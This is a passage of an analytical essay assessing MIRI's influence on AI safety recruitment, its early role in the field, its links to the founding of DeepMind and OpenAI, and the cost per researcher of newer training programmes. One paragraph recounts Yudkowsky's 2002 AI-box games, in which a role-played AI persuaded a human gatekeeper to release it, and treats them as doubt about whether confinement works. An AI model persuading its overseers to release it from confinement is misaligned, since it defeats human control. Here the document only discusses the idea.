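The published table has 27 entries, each with at least five mentions, and neither MIRI nor CFAR is among them. CFAR had been in the top five in answers to much the same question three years earlier, so its share had evidently fallen. MIRI's share probably fell too, though Open Philanthropy published no figure for it in either year. The 2023 answers mostly concern effects from 2020 to 2022, after the last known summer fellowship and nearly all of the AIRCS workshops.

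Yudkowsky's writing, by contrast, was still the fourth most common answer, and more than three times as many people named it as named LessWrong. People continue to find the essays and fiction without further spending, which weakens the case for a new grant based on them.

Bergal doesn't regard the sample as representative. Some respondents came through organisations that recruit and train people for the field, and all knew that a major funder of such work was asking. These cautions matter for the survey's most quotable result, that 60 percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* uses the result as evidence that recruiting and training people works, without mentioning how Open Philanthropy found the respondents. 80,000 Hours, which came second in the survey, has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

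### Credit that passes through people

Bergal also asked nine people how they came to work on AI risk. She chose them because they had started within about five years and were already doing work she considered important, so their answers illustrate the survey but don't add to its statistics. None of their career histories includes a MIRI workshop or fellowship. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. He still expected to go into finance until much later, when a university group, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed his mind. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, also read the book and LessWrong at school, but didn't expect advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020.

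Some of the other histories involve people who used to work at MIRI. Marius Hobbhahn recalled that Evan Hubinger, his mentor at MATS and a former MIRI researcher, had supported his idea of founding the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Adam Kaufman thought he probably owed his job at Redwood Research to a conversation in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who had once recruited programmers for MIRI and taught at AIRCS.

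MIRI gets no credit for such encounters in surveys, because respondents will naturally name Hubinger, Shlegeris, MATS or Redwood. The omission could be large. In 2020, on the one measure that allowed the comparison, conversations and other direct contact with particular people received about 30 percent of the credit, and organisations received about 40 percent. But MIRI deserves a share only if Hubinger and Shlegeris would have had less influence in the field without it, and the two stories contain no evidence on whether that is true.

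### Newer routes

More recent evidence is about where people train and whom employers want, so it is a weaker guide to what brought them into the field. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people at leading AI safety organisations answered questions about hiring. They most often recommended BlueDot Impact's courses, the Talos Fellowship and MATS, followed by fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA:AI and Pivotal. MIRI and CFAR's courses had ended too long before the survey to make this list.

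The newer programmes are also far larger. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support such training, estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. MIRI's fellowships and AIRCS together reached 300 to 350 people in five years.

Some claims about the newer programmes need the same caution as CFAR's claims about its alumni. 80,000 Hours writes that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. It also puts the whole field at just over 1,000 people in 2025. Unless almost everyone in AI safety has taken a BlueDot course, the two figures must be based on different definitions or the field must have grown very quickly. Some of the nearly 1,000 may also have had their jobs before they took the course. 80,000 Hours allows for this by supposing that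 BlueDot made each person only about 10 percent more likely to join the field, which would still amount to nearly 100 careers, but the 10 percent is an assumption that no survey supports.

Bergal also believes that many people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that more people now encounter the subject directly. This could help MIRI, which now works mainly on policy and public communication, but anyone it has recruited through that work would have entered the field too recently to appear in either of Open Philanthropy's surveys.

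## What did MIRI contribute as an early centre of the field?

Surveys provide little evidence of what MIRI did for the field in its first 15 years, so the history is more useful. Until about 2014, MIRI was one of very few organisations working on AI risk. It wrote about the problem, brought people together and helped other groups start. It also irritated many of the AI researchers whose help the field needed, and people close to it may have helped launch companies that set out to build the technology MIRI feared.

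### Early writing on the alignment problem

People worried about intelligent machines long before MIRI existed. Timelines Wiki quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Norbert Wiener had raised a similar concern in 1960, and a 1979 book on the history of AI included Edward Fredkin's account of how hard it would be to align such machines' goals with ours. All three men did their main work on other subjects.

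Yudkowsky worked mainly on Good's proviso. He published the first version of *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. Over the following years he argued that an AI system would not become kinder as it became more intelligent, and that a powerful system could end up harming people in pursuit of almost any goal. To test whether people could safely confine such a system, he began in 2002 playing an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The gatekeeper gave in each of the first three times. Three games with volunteers prove little about real systems, but they gave people a reason to doubt that confinement, the easiest answer to the problem, would work.

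According to MIRI, the leading AI textbook was prominently citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas by 2009, as did Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Open Philanthropy judged that MIRI had helped to publicise the alignment problem and make it more precise, and had generally discussed it at greater length than people who had been warning about AI for longer.

Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, deserves a large part of the credit. MIRI itself credited him and Yudkowsky with much of the early development of these ideas. It shared the credit for later making the subject respectable with the physicist Max Tegmark, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of the field.

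Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's contributions are hard to separate. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI introduced the field's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI system told to make paperclips destroys humanity to get the raw materials. Yudkowsky told the New York Times, for a profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, that the example rests on a misunderstanding of one of his ideas.

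### Would Bostrom's institute have done the same?

Bostrom published that paper two years after *Creating Friendly AI*, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, five years after MIRI. Because Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's work, MIRI may have contributed more than making the argument two years sooner and starting an organisation five years sooner. Without MIRI, Bostrom might have reached the subject later or written a weaker book.

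Other people were also coming to the problem independently. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence at some length in a 2004 book about catastrophes. MIRI later remarked that his analysis seemed independent of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, though it agreed with most of their basic points. Evidently, a capable person who took the prospect of such machines seriously could arrive at the argument alone.

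Without MIRI, the Oxford institute would probably have supplied most of the philosophical case, and people would have listened to it more readily because of the university's name. In 2013, MIRI itself gave the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge as a reason to leave outreach to them. A university research group would have been much less likely to build a large online community or teach weekend courses in clearer thinking, and it would certainly not have written *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A funder should therefore give MIRI modest credit for the early arguments and more for the following that grew up around them.

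### LessWrong, the essays and the Summit

That following began on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006 and where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. By 2010, LessWrong readers in Boston were holding monthly meetings. Nobody at MIRI had to organise these, so the site was an unusually cheap way to build a community.

LessWrong could also help a reader become a researcher. Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science, reviewed a long series of mathematics textbooks there and asked other readers what he should study next. He then devised a way to measure how much an AI system disrupts its surroundings, so that designers could limit the disruption, and worked on the subject with DeepMind's safety team. EA Funds gave him $30,000 in 2019. Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, doubted that this line of research would solve the main problems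 but thought many others should enter the field the way Turner had. Turner also planned to work on parts of MIRI's machine-learning agenda, so he had learned from MIRI's research as well as its website.

In 2010 Yudkowsky began a Harry Potter story that eventually ran to more than 600,000 words. It reached people who would never have read a mathematics textbook. The journalist who profiled him for the New York Times routinely meets employees of top AI companies who admit, a little sheepishly, that the book inspired their choice of career. This is impressive evidence of influence, but it is unclear how many of these employees work on making AI safe and how many on making it more powerful.

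MIRI can claim more credit for Yudkowsky's essays than an ordinary employer could. He left school after eighth grade because of poor health and never went back, so a university was unlikely to hire him to think about the future of AI. MIRI gave him a place to do it. However, a patron could have supported him without any institute, and his colleagues did not write the essays. It might be fair to give MIRI much of the credit for his freedom to write in the 2000s, but little for what readers have done with the essays since.

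By 2019, donors could pay to spread the writing without funding MIRI. In the same round as MIRI's $50,000 grant, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $28,000 to give copies of the Harry Potter story to winners of two international mathematics competitions. A private donor paid for the copies before the fund's parent organisation had decided whether to fund them.

The Singularity Summit was more clearly a contribution by MIRI as an institution, since a yearly conference needs an organiser and a budget. But MIRI shared the hosting, and the investor Peter Thiel helped pay for the event. The Summit's best-documented consequence is that it helped DeepMind find its first major investor, which many people in AI safety would not count as a benefit.

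### Helping other organisations to start

MIRI's early support for CFAR and the summer programme SPARC came when it was likely to matter. Before 2013, Thiel and Tallinn were the main funders of the few groups working on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy did not make the subject a focus until years later. A small organisation that lost its first supporter in 2012 would have had few others to apply to. It is harder to judge how much good MIRI's support did. SPARC's students were still at school, so any effect on AI safety would have taken many years to appear, and Open Philanthropy did not name any who had gone into the field.

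MIRI acted mainly as host to AI Impacts, a project that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive. The project began in 2014, and the following year MIRI received about $50,000 on its behalf. One of its researchers, Tegan McCaslin, later left and received $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund to study similar questions independently. Habryka argued that it is cheaper to help someone who has already earned a field's trust than to find an outsider, who may need several years to earn it. If he was right, hosting a small project still has a benefit after its staff leave, because others in the field already know what they can do.

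MIRI's researchers were still vouching for people in 2019, as one would expect at the centre of a field. That spring the fund gave $30,000 each to three independent researchers who were trying to clarify basic concepts in AI safety, and the manager who chose them expected MIRI's researchers to assess the quality of their work. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had come to MIRI through its first summer fellowship, had recommended one of the three. But all three were doing the sort of foundational thinking MIRI favoured, so a funder who distrusted MIRI's taste in research had little reason to value its opinion of their work.

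MIRI may have had its greatest effect on funders. Tallinn named MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. In 2021 his giving reached $15–20 million, much of it for AI safety, though it grew that year largely because the cryptocurrency Ethereum had risen in price. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decisions to investigate AI risk and then to make it a focus area. Its later grants in the field far exceeded anything it gave to MIRI.

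If MIRI brought even a small part of that money into the field sooner, its early donors got excellent value. But Open Philanthropy did not say how much the conversations had mattered, and Karnofsky was unconvinced by MIRI's arguments in 2012. By the time he changed his mind, Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* and leading AI researchers had begun to discuss the danger openly.

### The Future of Life Institute and Puerto Rico

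The most ambitious claim for MIRI's wider influence concerns the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of that year (Conn, 2015), reports that about 80 people attended and that essentially all of them had signed an open letter on AI safety by the end. Elon Musk then promised $10 million for research. Nearly 300 groups applied for the money, and 37 shared the first $7 million, part of which came from Open Philanthropy.

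MIRI's own project received $83,000 a year for three years, less than 4 percent of that first round. Nearly all the rest went to people outside MIRI whose work did not depend on agent foundations. If MIRI helped bring the conference about, the round is a very strong example of the secondary rationale.

CFAR set out how this might have happened in its 2017 case studies. The chain has five steps:

1. MIRI gave CFAR its early support and spun it off in 2012.
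2. Many members of Boston's rationality community attended CFAR's workshops between 2011 and 2013. In 2013 some of them set up a shared house, Citadel, on the model of similar houses in California and New York.
3. Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn attended a CFAR workshop in March 2013. That autumn they got to know the Boston group, and Tegmark and Tallinn met Victoria Krakovna on a visit to Citadel.
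4. These four founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 with a fifth person, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who was not a CFAR alumnus.
5. Volunteers did much of the work of launching the institute and planning the conference. Some came from the Boston community, and they used Citadel as a base.

Tegmark called CFAR "instrumental in the birth" of the institute and said that meeting so many talented idealists had given him confidence. This is strong testimony from the person best placed to know. The third step in the chain is the weakest. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had worked together on a conference in 2011, and in 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark were already looking for more to do about existential risk. Tallinn had also helped found the Cambridge centre. These people did not need a workshop to interest them in the subject or to introduce them to one another.

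CFAR also did not create the Boston community, which was meeting monthly in 2010. This counts against CFAR but partly in favour of MIRI, because the meetings grew out of LessWrong. Jim Babcock, a member of the Boston group, guessed that without CFAR there would have been no Citadel in 2013 and the community would have been much less able to help. Krakovna guessed that without the rationality community the institute probably would not have taken the form it did, and there might have been no conference in January 2015. She also thought some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk. Both had taken part in the events they were guessing about, and they gave their guesses to an organisation that was collecting evidence of its own influence.

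A donor using this history needs to discount each link. To take some invented figures, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that CFAR would not have existed without MIRI, a 50 percent chance that the Boston group would have been too weak to help without CFAR, and a 50 percent chance that there would have been no conference that January without the group's help. The chance that the conference depended on MIRI in this way is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Anyone who credits MIRI with the whole conference is in effect assuming that all three chances are 100 percent. Someone might also have held a similar meeting a year later, in which case MIRI's help brought the meeting forward by a year.

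MIRI also helped more directly. Soares was heavily involved in MIRI's preparations for the conference, and MIRI published the seven papers of its technical agenda itself so that people there could read and cite them. The list of research priorities that accompanied the open letter included problems MIRI was working on. This part of MIRI's contribution is the easiest to document, but its value depends the most on the worth of the research.

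The podcast episode *EP 7* gives a less flattering account of MIRI's part. Tegmark organised the conference because the debate about AI had become "completely dysfunctional". Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom expressed concerns, while AI researchers either gave the matter no thought or felt threatened. In this account, Yudkowsky helped create the need for the conference by raising the problem but failing to persuade the people who could work on it.

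### Harm to the field's reputation

Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's manner was partly to blame for that failure. It described MIRI's communication as idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It thought others were reluctant to work on the problem in case colleagues associated them with MIRI. It also mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff, and saw potential for more harm of this kind. It published no names, examples or numbers, but four of its technical advisers worked in or near machine learning and would have heard such complaints first-hand.

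This harm weakens the secondary rationale because many of the people best able to do useful work outside agent foundations were machine-learning researchers at universities or companies, and they had the most to lose from an association with MIRI.

Anyone who raised the subject would have met some of the hostility. MIRI recalled that reviewers had more than once rejected its papers as interesting but too strange in their motivation, and it began to submit versions that left most of that out. It blamed the history of AI, in which researchers had repeatedly promised too much and then lost their funding. On this view, people in the field disliked talk of human-level AI, however politely anyone raised it.

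The 2015 Puerto Rico conference is some evidence against that view. When an MIT professor invited AI researchers to a private meeting and asked them to sign a moderate letter, nearly all of them did. The evidence is weak, because people who accept an invitation to discuss the dangers of AI are more open-minded than most, and AI had advanced quickly by then. Still, attitudes changed so fast that the messenger and the tone probably mattered. More than a year after the conference, Open Philanthropy still thought MIRI was putting people off.

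The problem was wider than MIRI. A co-founder of CFAR who had also worked at MIRI wrote in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that many opponents of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who dismisses the risk of extinction, had lowered the quality of the debate around him. The writer regretted not having objected sooner, but did not single out MIRI. Yudkowsky still divides even his admirers, some of whom wish he were more polished. Before the tour for his 2025 book, he trimmed his beard and replaced a golden top hat with a cap after what he called "observer feedback".

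### Did MIRI's circle speed up AI?

The most serious charge is that people around MIRI helped to create the companies now racing to build artificial general intelligence. For DeepMind, the evidence is good. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel in 2010, according to the New York Times profile, and Thiel became their first major investor. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, places the meeting between Thiel and the co-founder Demis Hassabis at the annual conference that Yudkowsky hosted. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) instead describes a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis got Thiel's interest by talking about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. The accounts are compatible if the conference or Yudkowsky provided the introduction and the party followed. They are not fully independent, because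 Business Insider also took its story from the New York Times.

Thiel's money was important to DeepMind. When Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million, his Founders Fund held 27 percent of the shares and Hassabis held 21 percent, according to the company filings in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Tallinn's investment fund joined in later rounds and ended up with about 1 percent.

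The evidence about OpenAI is vaguer. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". He suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman took part in the decision to start OpenAI, so his account is useful evidence. But he did not explain what part Yudkowsky had played in it, and he may also have been teasing Yudkowsky, who wants OpenAI shut down. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeats Altman's remark but adds no evidence.

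Yudkowsky agrees that there was a connection and regards it as a disaster. In a remark reproduced by Quotewise, a collection of quotations, he traces OpenAI to a conference about the risk of an AI catastrophe and calls it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He seems to have meant the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which Musk attended before co-founding OpenAI that December. Big Think reports that Yudkowsky told an interviewer he concluded on the day OpenAI launched that humanity would probably not survive.

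If MIRI deserves a fifth of the credit for the research grants that came out of the Puerto Rico conference, it therefore also deserves a fifth of the blame for whatever the conference did to bring about OpenAI. The chain of causes continues to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and others founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI.

Defenders of MIRI's circle reply that these companies, or others like them, would have arisen anyway. DeepMind's founders already intended to build advanced AI when they met Thiel, and Hassabis had prepared carefully to win him over. Someone that determined would have approached other investors. By 2014 Google was willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, so demand for this research no longer depended on one investor. The reply is less convincing for 2010, when very few investors would consider a start-up with such a goal. The introduction most likely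 led DeepMind to grow sooner than it otherwise would have, perhaps by a year or two, though nobody can measure this.

Whether OpenAI would have been founded without MIRI is harder to judge. Musk and Altman had the money and contacts to start a laboratory without MIRI's help. But OpenAI's founders presented the laboratory as a response to the dangers of AI, and fewer people would have been thinking about those dangers without MIRI and Bostrom.

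Defenders also argue that the world is safer with these companies in the lead than it would be with firms that had never heard of the alignment problem. DeepMind and OpenAI have employed many safety researchers. One of them, Krakovna, met DeepMind's leaders at the Puerto Rico conference, which eventually led to her job there. Yudkowsky rejects this defence. He thinks some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better than the rest of the industry, but that this makes no difference and the law should treat all the companies alike.

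Funders knew about the charge that concern about AI had sped up its development. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, told an interviewer that the scientist Michael Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up progress. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the effect was clearly bad.

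Whether the acceleration was bad depends on how much danger a faster race adds and how much of that danger the companies' safety work removes. MIRI's funders had reason to count it as a harm, because they gave in the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, though someone who expects advanced AI to be mostly safe may welcome it. The harm could be very large, since a few dozen extra safety researchers might not make up for losing a year in which the whole field could have prepared.

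It matters who gets the blame for harms, just as it matters who gets the credit for benefits. The introduction to Thiel came from Yudkowsky and perhaps from the Summit, not from agent foundations or the summer fellowships. Davis (2025) describes a book then in progress by the journalist Cade Metz, which would present an obscure internet ideology as "a driving force in the shadows" behind the people making DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That claim is about the ideas of a whole movement, and MIRI was near the centre of the movement but did not control what its members did.

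### What later donors could infer

Nearly everything described here happened before Open Philanthropy's first general-support grant to MIRI in 2016. Later grants could only pay for MIRI to do something comparable again, and by then its position had changed. In 2005, a person worried about advanced AI could join one of two organisations. By the end of 2016, there were also the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and a growing safety effort at OpenAI. Someone who wanted to meet colleagues, find a job or raise money no longer had to start with MIRI.

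The early years are better evidence of the staff's judgement. The staff noticed an important problem when almost nobody else was working on it, and a donor might reasonably expect them to notice another. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly when it said that MIRI might again do good in ways that were hard to predict. But MIRI also helped DeepMind get its first large investment, which was just as hard to predict, so a donor who expects more surprises from MIRI should expect some of them to be harmful.

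Although MIRI could not undo the introduction to Thiel, it could change how it spoke to AI researchers. Open Philanthropy planned to use its growing contact with MIRI's staff partly to discuss its concerns about their conduct. If those discussions led MIRI to put fewer people off, the grant helped recruitment somewhat, even without funding workshops.

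## Could the same benefits have been bought without funding the research?

By about 2022, donors could get most of the same benefits without funding the research. They could fund organisations that only trained newcomers, and within a few years these had reached more people than MIRI's courses ever did. In 2015 donors largely could not do this, because hardly anyone besides MIRI could teach the subject or hire the people who had learned it.

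### The case for funding both

In 2015, a donor who wanted to fund recruitment for AI safety but not MIRI's research had almost nowhere else to give. AI Safety Camp, probably the oldest surviving programme devoted to training newcomers, began in 2018. CFAR organised a course in 2015, but it needed MIRI's researchers to teach the mathematics. MIRI was also raising money for the organisation as a whole. Soares (2015) thanked 263 donors for $631,957 in the summer of the first fellowship, and looked forward to what "our research team can do this year".

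People who are working on a problem also make better teachers than people who have only read about it. When the training programme MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024, 72 percent of respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant portion of its value. Alumni got less from mentors who had little time or experience. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes that people in the field's shared offices in Berkeley and London hear a lot that researchers never publish. He thought this would be hard to reproduce elsewhere because it requires people "whose time is super valuable".

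But a programme can get a mentor's time without paying for the mentor's research. MATS's mentors are volunteers, and other organisations pay their salaries. If a mentor earns $250,000 a year and spends a tenth of their working time on one fellow for ten weeks, that time is worth about $4,800, far less than a research team costs. In 2015, however, money couldn't have bought much mentoring, because only a handful of people knew the subject well enough to teach it, and several of them worked at MIRI.

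Recruits need jobs as well as teachers. Kidd recalled that in the summer of 2022, when money for AI safety was plentiful, many hopeful newcomers moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and "very few people got jobs". MIRI could hire some of its trainees, which few organisations could do in 2015. But these jobs were in MIRI's own research, so they support the secondary rationale only where people later left for other work, as Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris did.

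### Paying for recruitment on its own

Most of a general grant to MIRI paid for salaries and other running costs. In 2018, AIRCS, interns and retraining grants made up at most about a sixth of MIRI's spending, not counting the summer fellowship, whose cost is unknown. A donor who cared only about recruitment therefore gave about six dollars for every dollar spent on it, and could have funded it directly, as the Long-Term Future Fund partly did with its 2019 grant to CFAR.

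Open Philanthropy tried funding recruitment without research at MIRI itself. In June 2018, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, it recommended $150,000 for programmers and other technical people who were considering moving into AI risk work. Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI would give each of them a stipend and some guidance for three to six months so they could leave their jobs and study full-time.

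By late 2018 three people had received stipends. Two had finished, and both had reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, a technique in which an AI system learns by trial and error. One then got a job in AI safety. The other became a data scientist and hoped to work on safety later. Neither MIRI nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published what became of the third person or of the rest of the money. If the $54,000 that MIRI spent on retraining that year went to these three, they received an average of $18,000 each, and a donor would have paid $54,000 for one known entrant to the field. Three people are far too few to establish a success rate, and MIRI chose people who were already mostly sure they wanted to work on safety.

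The stipends also depended on MIRI's other work. Shlegeris had met all three recipients while recruiting for MIRI, and anyone else interested had to email him because the scheme had no public application page. Although Open Philanthropy could fund recruitment separately, it still relied on MIRI's network to find recruits and on MIRI's staff to judge them.

Earmarking money for recruitment doesn't guarantee more recruitment. Suppose MIRI plans to spend $300,000 of its own money on workshops and a donor gives it another $300,000 only for workshops. MIRI can hold the workshops it had planned and move its own $300,000 to research. Habryka had a similar worry about AIRCS, which he expected MIRI to pay for in any case. The retraining stipends probably avoided the problem because they seem to have been a new activity.

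That same year, Open Philanthropy also funded seven doctoral researchers in machine learning who did not need MIRI. It chose them from more than 180 applicants and awarded them fellowships worth about $1,245,000 over five years, or $178,000 each. In 2016 it had given the supply of careful safety researchers as a reason for funding MIRI. Two years later it was funding some of these researchers at universities, where their work did not depend on agent foundations. It's unclear how many researchers the fellowships added, because Open Philanthropy picked people who already wanted to make the long-term effects of AI central to their work.

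### Programmes that only train people

MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 as a pilot with five participants, including Kidd. They had all taken an online course run from Cambridge that later became BlueDot Impact, and Hubinger, whom MIRI had hired in 2019, mentored them. The programme now takes about 120 fellows at a time, matches them with about 100 mentors and gives them a stipend, housing and office space. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move from two cohorts a year to three.

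Open Philanthropy has paid for much of this growth. In May 2024 it recommended grants of $3,382,029 (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) and $2,381,609 (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) for the same two cohorts. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a further $23.6 million over two years from May 2025, though the site marks the entry as having failed a source check. If the entry is right, that grant alone was larger than Open Philanthropy's four general-support grants to MIRI combined.

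In November 2025 Kidd put the cost of an additional fellow at $40,800. MATS had 446 alumni by then, and he reported that 80 percent of those from before 2025 were working on AI safety. The 80 percent figure is hard to check against MATS's surveys because the result depends heavily on what the alumni who didn't reply were doing. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of the alumni of the first four cohorts (72 people) responded, and 78 percent of them were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. The share among all alumni of those cohorts could therefore have been anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90 percent, if all of them were.

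The next survey had the same problem. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 of the 446 alumni replied to MATS, or about 28 percent. In eight of the nine cohorts it analysed, at least 90 percent of respondents were at an AI safety organisation. MATS warned that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treated the results as an upper bound. The categories must also overlap, since 94 percent of respondents in the latest cohort were at a safety organisation and 100 percent were at a frontier AI company.

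For example, only four people whose last cohort was the spring 2024 extension replied to the 2025 survey, and all four worked at an AI safety organisation. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives the cohort's size as 36. Within five months of finishing, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety and 22 percent were doing some related work, which leaves 17 percent doing neither. Some of them may have found jobs in the field over the following year, but four replies can't establish that everyone did.

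AI Safety Camp is much cheaper. Its participants work part-time and online in small teams, each with a more experienced research lead. Its organisers commissioned an outside assessment, Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. The directors of the firm that produced it were alumni of the camp, although Holton investigated independently.

Holton and Yagudin looked at 101 attendees of three of the online camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them first published on AI after the camp. After excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, they were left with eight people, or 7.9 percent of the 101, whose careers had plausibly turned towards AI safety because of the camp.

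They also surveyed alumni, and 24 replied. Four called the camp pivotal, which is 17 percent of respondents but only 1.6 percent of all 249 participants. Holton and Yagudin settled on an estimate of 5 to 10 percent and were 70 percent confident that the true rate lay in this range. A camp for 100 people cost between $60,000 and $300,000, so each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000, most likely $12,000 to $30,000.

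ERA offers a ten-week, fully funded fellowship in Cambridge (C2D3, *ERA*). Its published results are the least useful for this comparison because they don't show what the typical fellow did next. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports that it has supported more than 200 fellows and names 27 who work at organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute. ERA chose these 27 because they work on risks from frontier AI.

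| Programme | People reached | Length | Cost per place | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer fellowships (MIRI and CFAR) | About 109 | 2–3 weeks | Unknown | 3 researchers at MIRI from the first course |
| AIRCS (MIRI and CFAR) | About 235 | 4 days | Up to $3,500, plus some of CFAR's costs | 12 in technical safety research by the end of 2019 |
| MATS | 446 by November 2025 | About 10 weeks | $40,800 | 80% of alumni from before 2025 in AI safety |
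| AI Safety Camp | At least 249 | A few weeks or more, part-time | $600–$3,000 | 5–10% became researchers because of the camp |
| ERA | Over 200 | 10 weeks | Unknown | 27 selected alumni |

The newer programmes choose from many more applicants, which makes their results look better without necessarily adding anyone to the field. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, and about 120 received offers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many such fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The people selected would often have done well anyway. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend.

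A programme could learn a lot about its effect by comparing the last people it accepted with the first people it rejected, because the two groups are nearly equal in ability. As of 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, ERA and AI Safety Camp, had published such a comparison, and neither had MIRI or CFAR. The 2018 summer fellowship would have been a good candidate for one because it turned away most of its applicants.

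### What does one more researcher cost?

The cost of adding a researcher to the field is

cost per place ÷ (share of participants who enter the field × share of those who would not have entered otherwise).

For AIRCS, we use the highest estimate of MIRI's cost, $3,500 per place, and CFAR's count of 12 researchers from about 240 places, or 5 percent. CFAR made two estimates of how many of the 12 would not have entered the field without the workshops, about four and about nine. If we trust CFAR's judgement, the share is between a third and three quarters.

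For MATS, we use Kidd's figures of $40,800 and 80 percent. Nobody has measured how many of its alumni would have entered the field without it, so we assume a range of 10 to 50 percent. We also include a donor who supports AIRCS through a general grant to MIRI, assuming that a sixth of the grant goes to recruitment and that all of that recruitment works as well as AIRCS.

| Route | Cost per place | Share who enter | Cost per entrant | Share who would not have entered otherwise | Cost per added researcher |
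|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRCS, paid for directly | $3,500 | 5% | $70,000 | 33–75% | $93,000–$210,000 |
| AIRCS, through general support | $21,000 | 5% | $420,000 | 33–75% | $560,000–$1,260,000 |
| MATS | $40,800 | 80% | $51,000 | 10–50% | $102,000–$510,000 |

A place at MATS costs almost 12 times as much as one at AIRCS, but MATS fellows are 16 times as likely to enter the field, so MATS costs about a quarter less per entrant. It also costs about a quarter less per added researcher, meaning one who would otherwise have stayed out, if the same share of each programme's entrants would have come anyway. AIRCS is cheaper per added researcher if that share is much larger for MATS. For example, if a third of AIRCS's entrants and a fifth of MATS's would otherwise have stayed out, an added researcher costs $210,000 through AIRCS and $255,000 through MATS.

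The comparison therefore depends on what the participants would otherwise have done, for which there is the least evidence. There is some reason to think AIRCS made more difference to what its participants did. It invited programmers such as Arthur Milchior who doubted that AI was dangerous, whereas people apply to MATS because they already want to work on AI safety.

Other assumptions matter less, though they could reverse the order. If only 36 percent of MATS alumni entered the field, MATS's cost per entrant would be $113,000. AIRCS would look more expensive if the estimate counted CFAR's unpaid share of the workshops, or adjusted for the rise in prices of more than a quarter between 2018 and 2025. AIRCS also left more of the training to employers, because people are much less ready to do research after a four-day workshop than after ten weeks on a project.

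General support is the most expensive route in the table, even though the comparison is biased in its favour. A donor who thought MIRI's research worthless could have funded the recruitment of about six times as many people by paying for AIRCS directly, provided that MIRI used the money to hold extra workshops. The other five-sixths of general support can be defended as paying for the researchers who taught and hired the recruits, but MIRI's other donors were already paying them, so a funder who wanted only recruitment didn't need to add to that funding.

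The estimate for the camp, $6,000 to $60,000, is lower than any of these, but Holton and Yagudin counted anyone whose career had plausibly turned towards AI safety, including some who had published only once. They also estimated that paying an independent researcher costs about $80,000 a year, so finding recruits is a small part of the expense for a funder who will have to support them afterwards.

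Some people also need more than one programme. One commenter on the assessment attended the camp and then two rounds of MATS, and 139 of 647 alumni of nine fellowships had attended at least one other. The full cost of such a career is the total spent on it by all the programmes.

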